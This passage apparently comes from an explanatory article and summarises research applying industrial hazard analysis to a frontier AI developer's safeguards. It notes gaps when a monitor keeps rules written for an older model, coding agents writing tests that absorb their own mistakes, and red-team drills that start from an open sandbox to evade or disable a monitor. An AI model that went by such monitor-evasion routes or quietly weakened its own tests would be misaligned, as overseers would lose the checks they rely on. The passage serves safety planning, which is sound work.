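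Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes other ways for safeguards to fail together. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI applied hazard analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a description of a typical frontier developer, which they pieced together from companies' public documents. They used these methods to look for accidents that can happen even when every part does its job correctly. For example, a company may leave a gap in its safeguards by starting to use a new model while its monitor still has rules designed for the old one.

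Coding agents can also weaken the tests. When agents write much of a company's code, they often write its tests too, and later agents and human reviewers treat both as a guide to what is normal. A mistake the agents make consistently can therefore become part of the tests that should catch it. The researchers also warn that staff tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. Before deleting such a rule, staff should stage the danger it covers and see whether the rule flags it.

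Drills that cross several layers would test for some of these failures. A red team could start with the sandbox already open and try to evade the monitor, or disable the monitor without warning and time how long staff take to notice. The company could use the results instead of multiplying the layers' separate success rates. But drills can't cover a failure nobody has imagined, and for a very capable model the company may be unable to put a credible upper limit on the chance of one. In that case, it would have to give the model less access or not run it.
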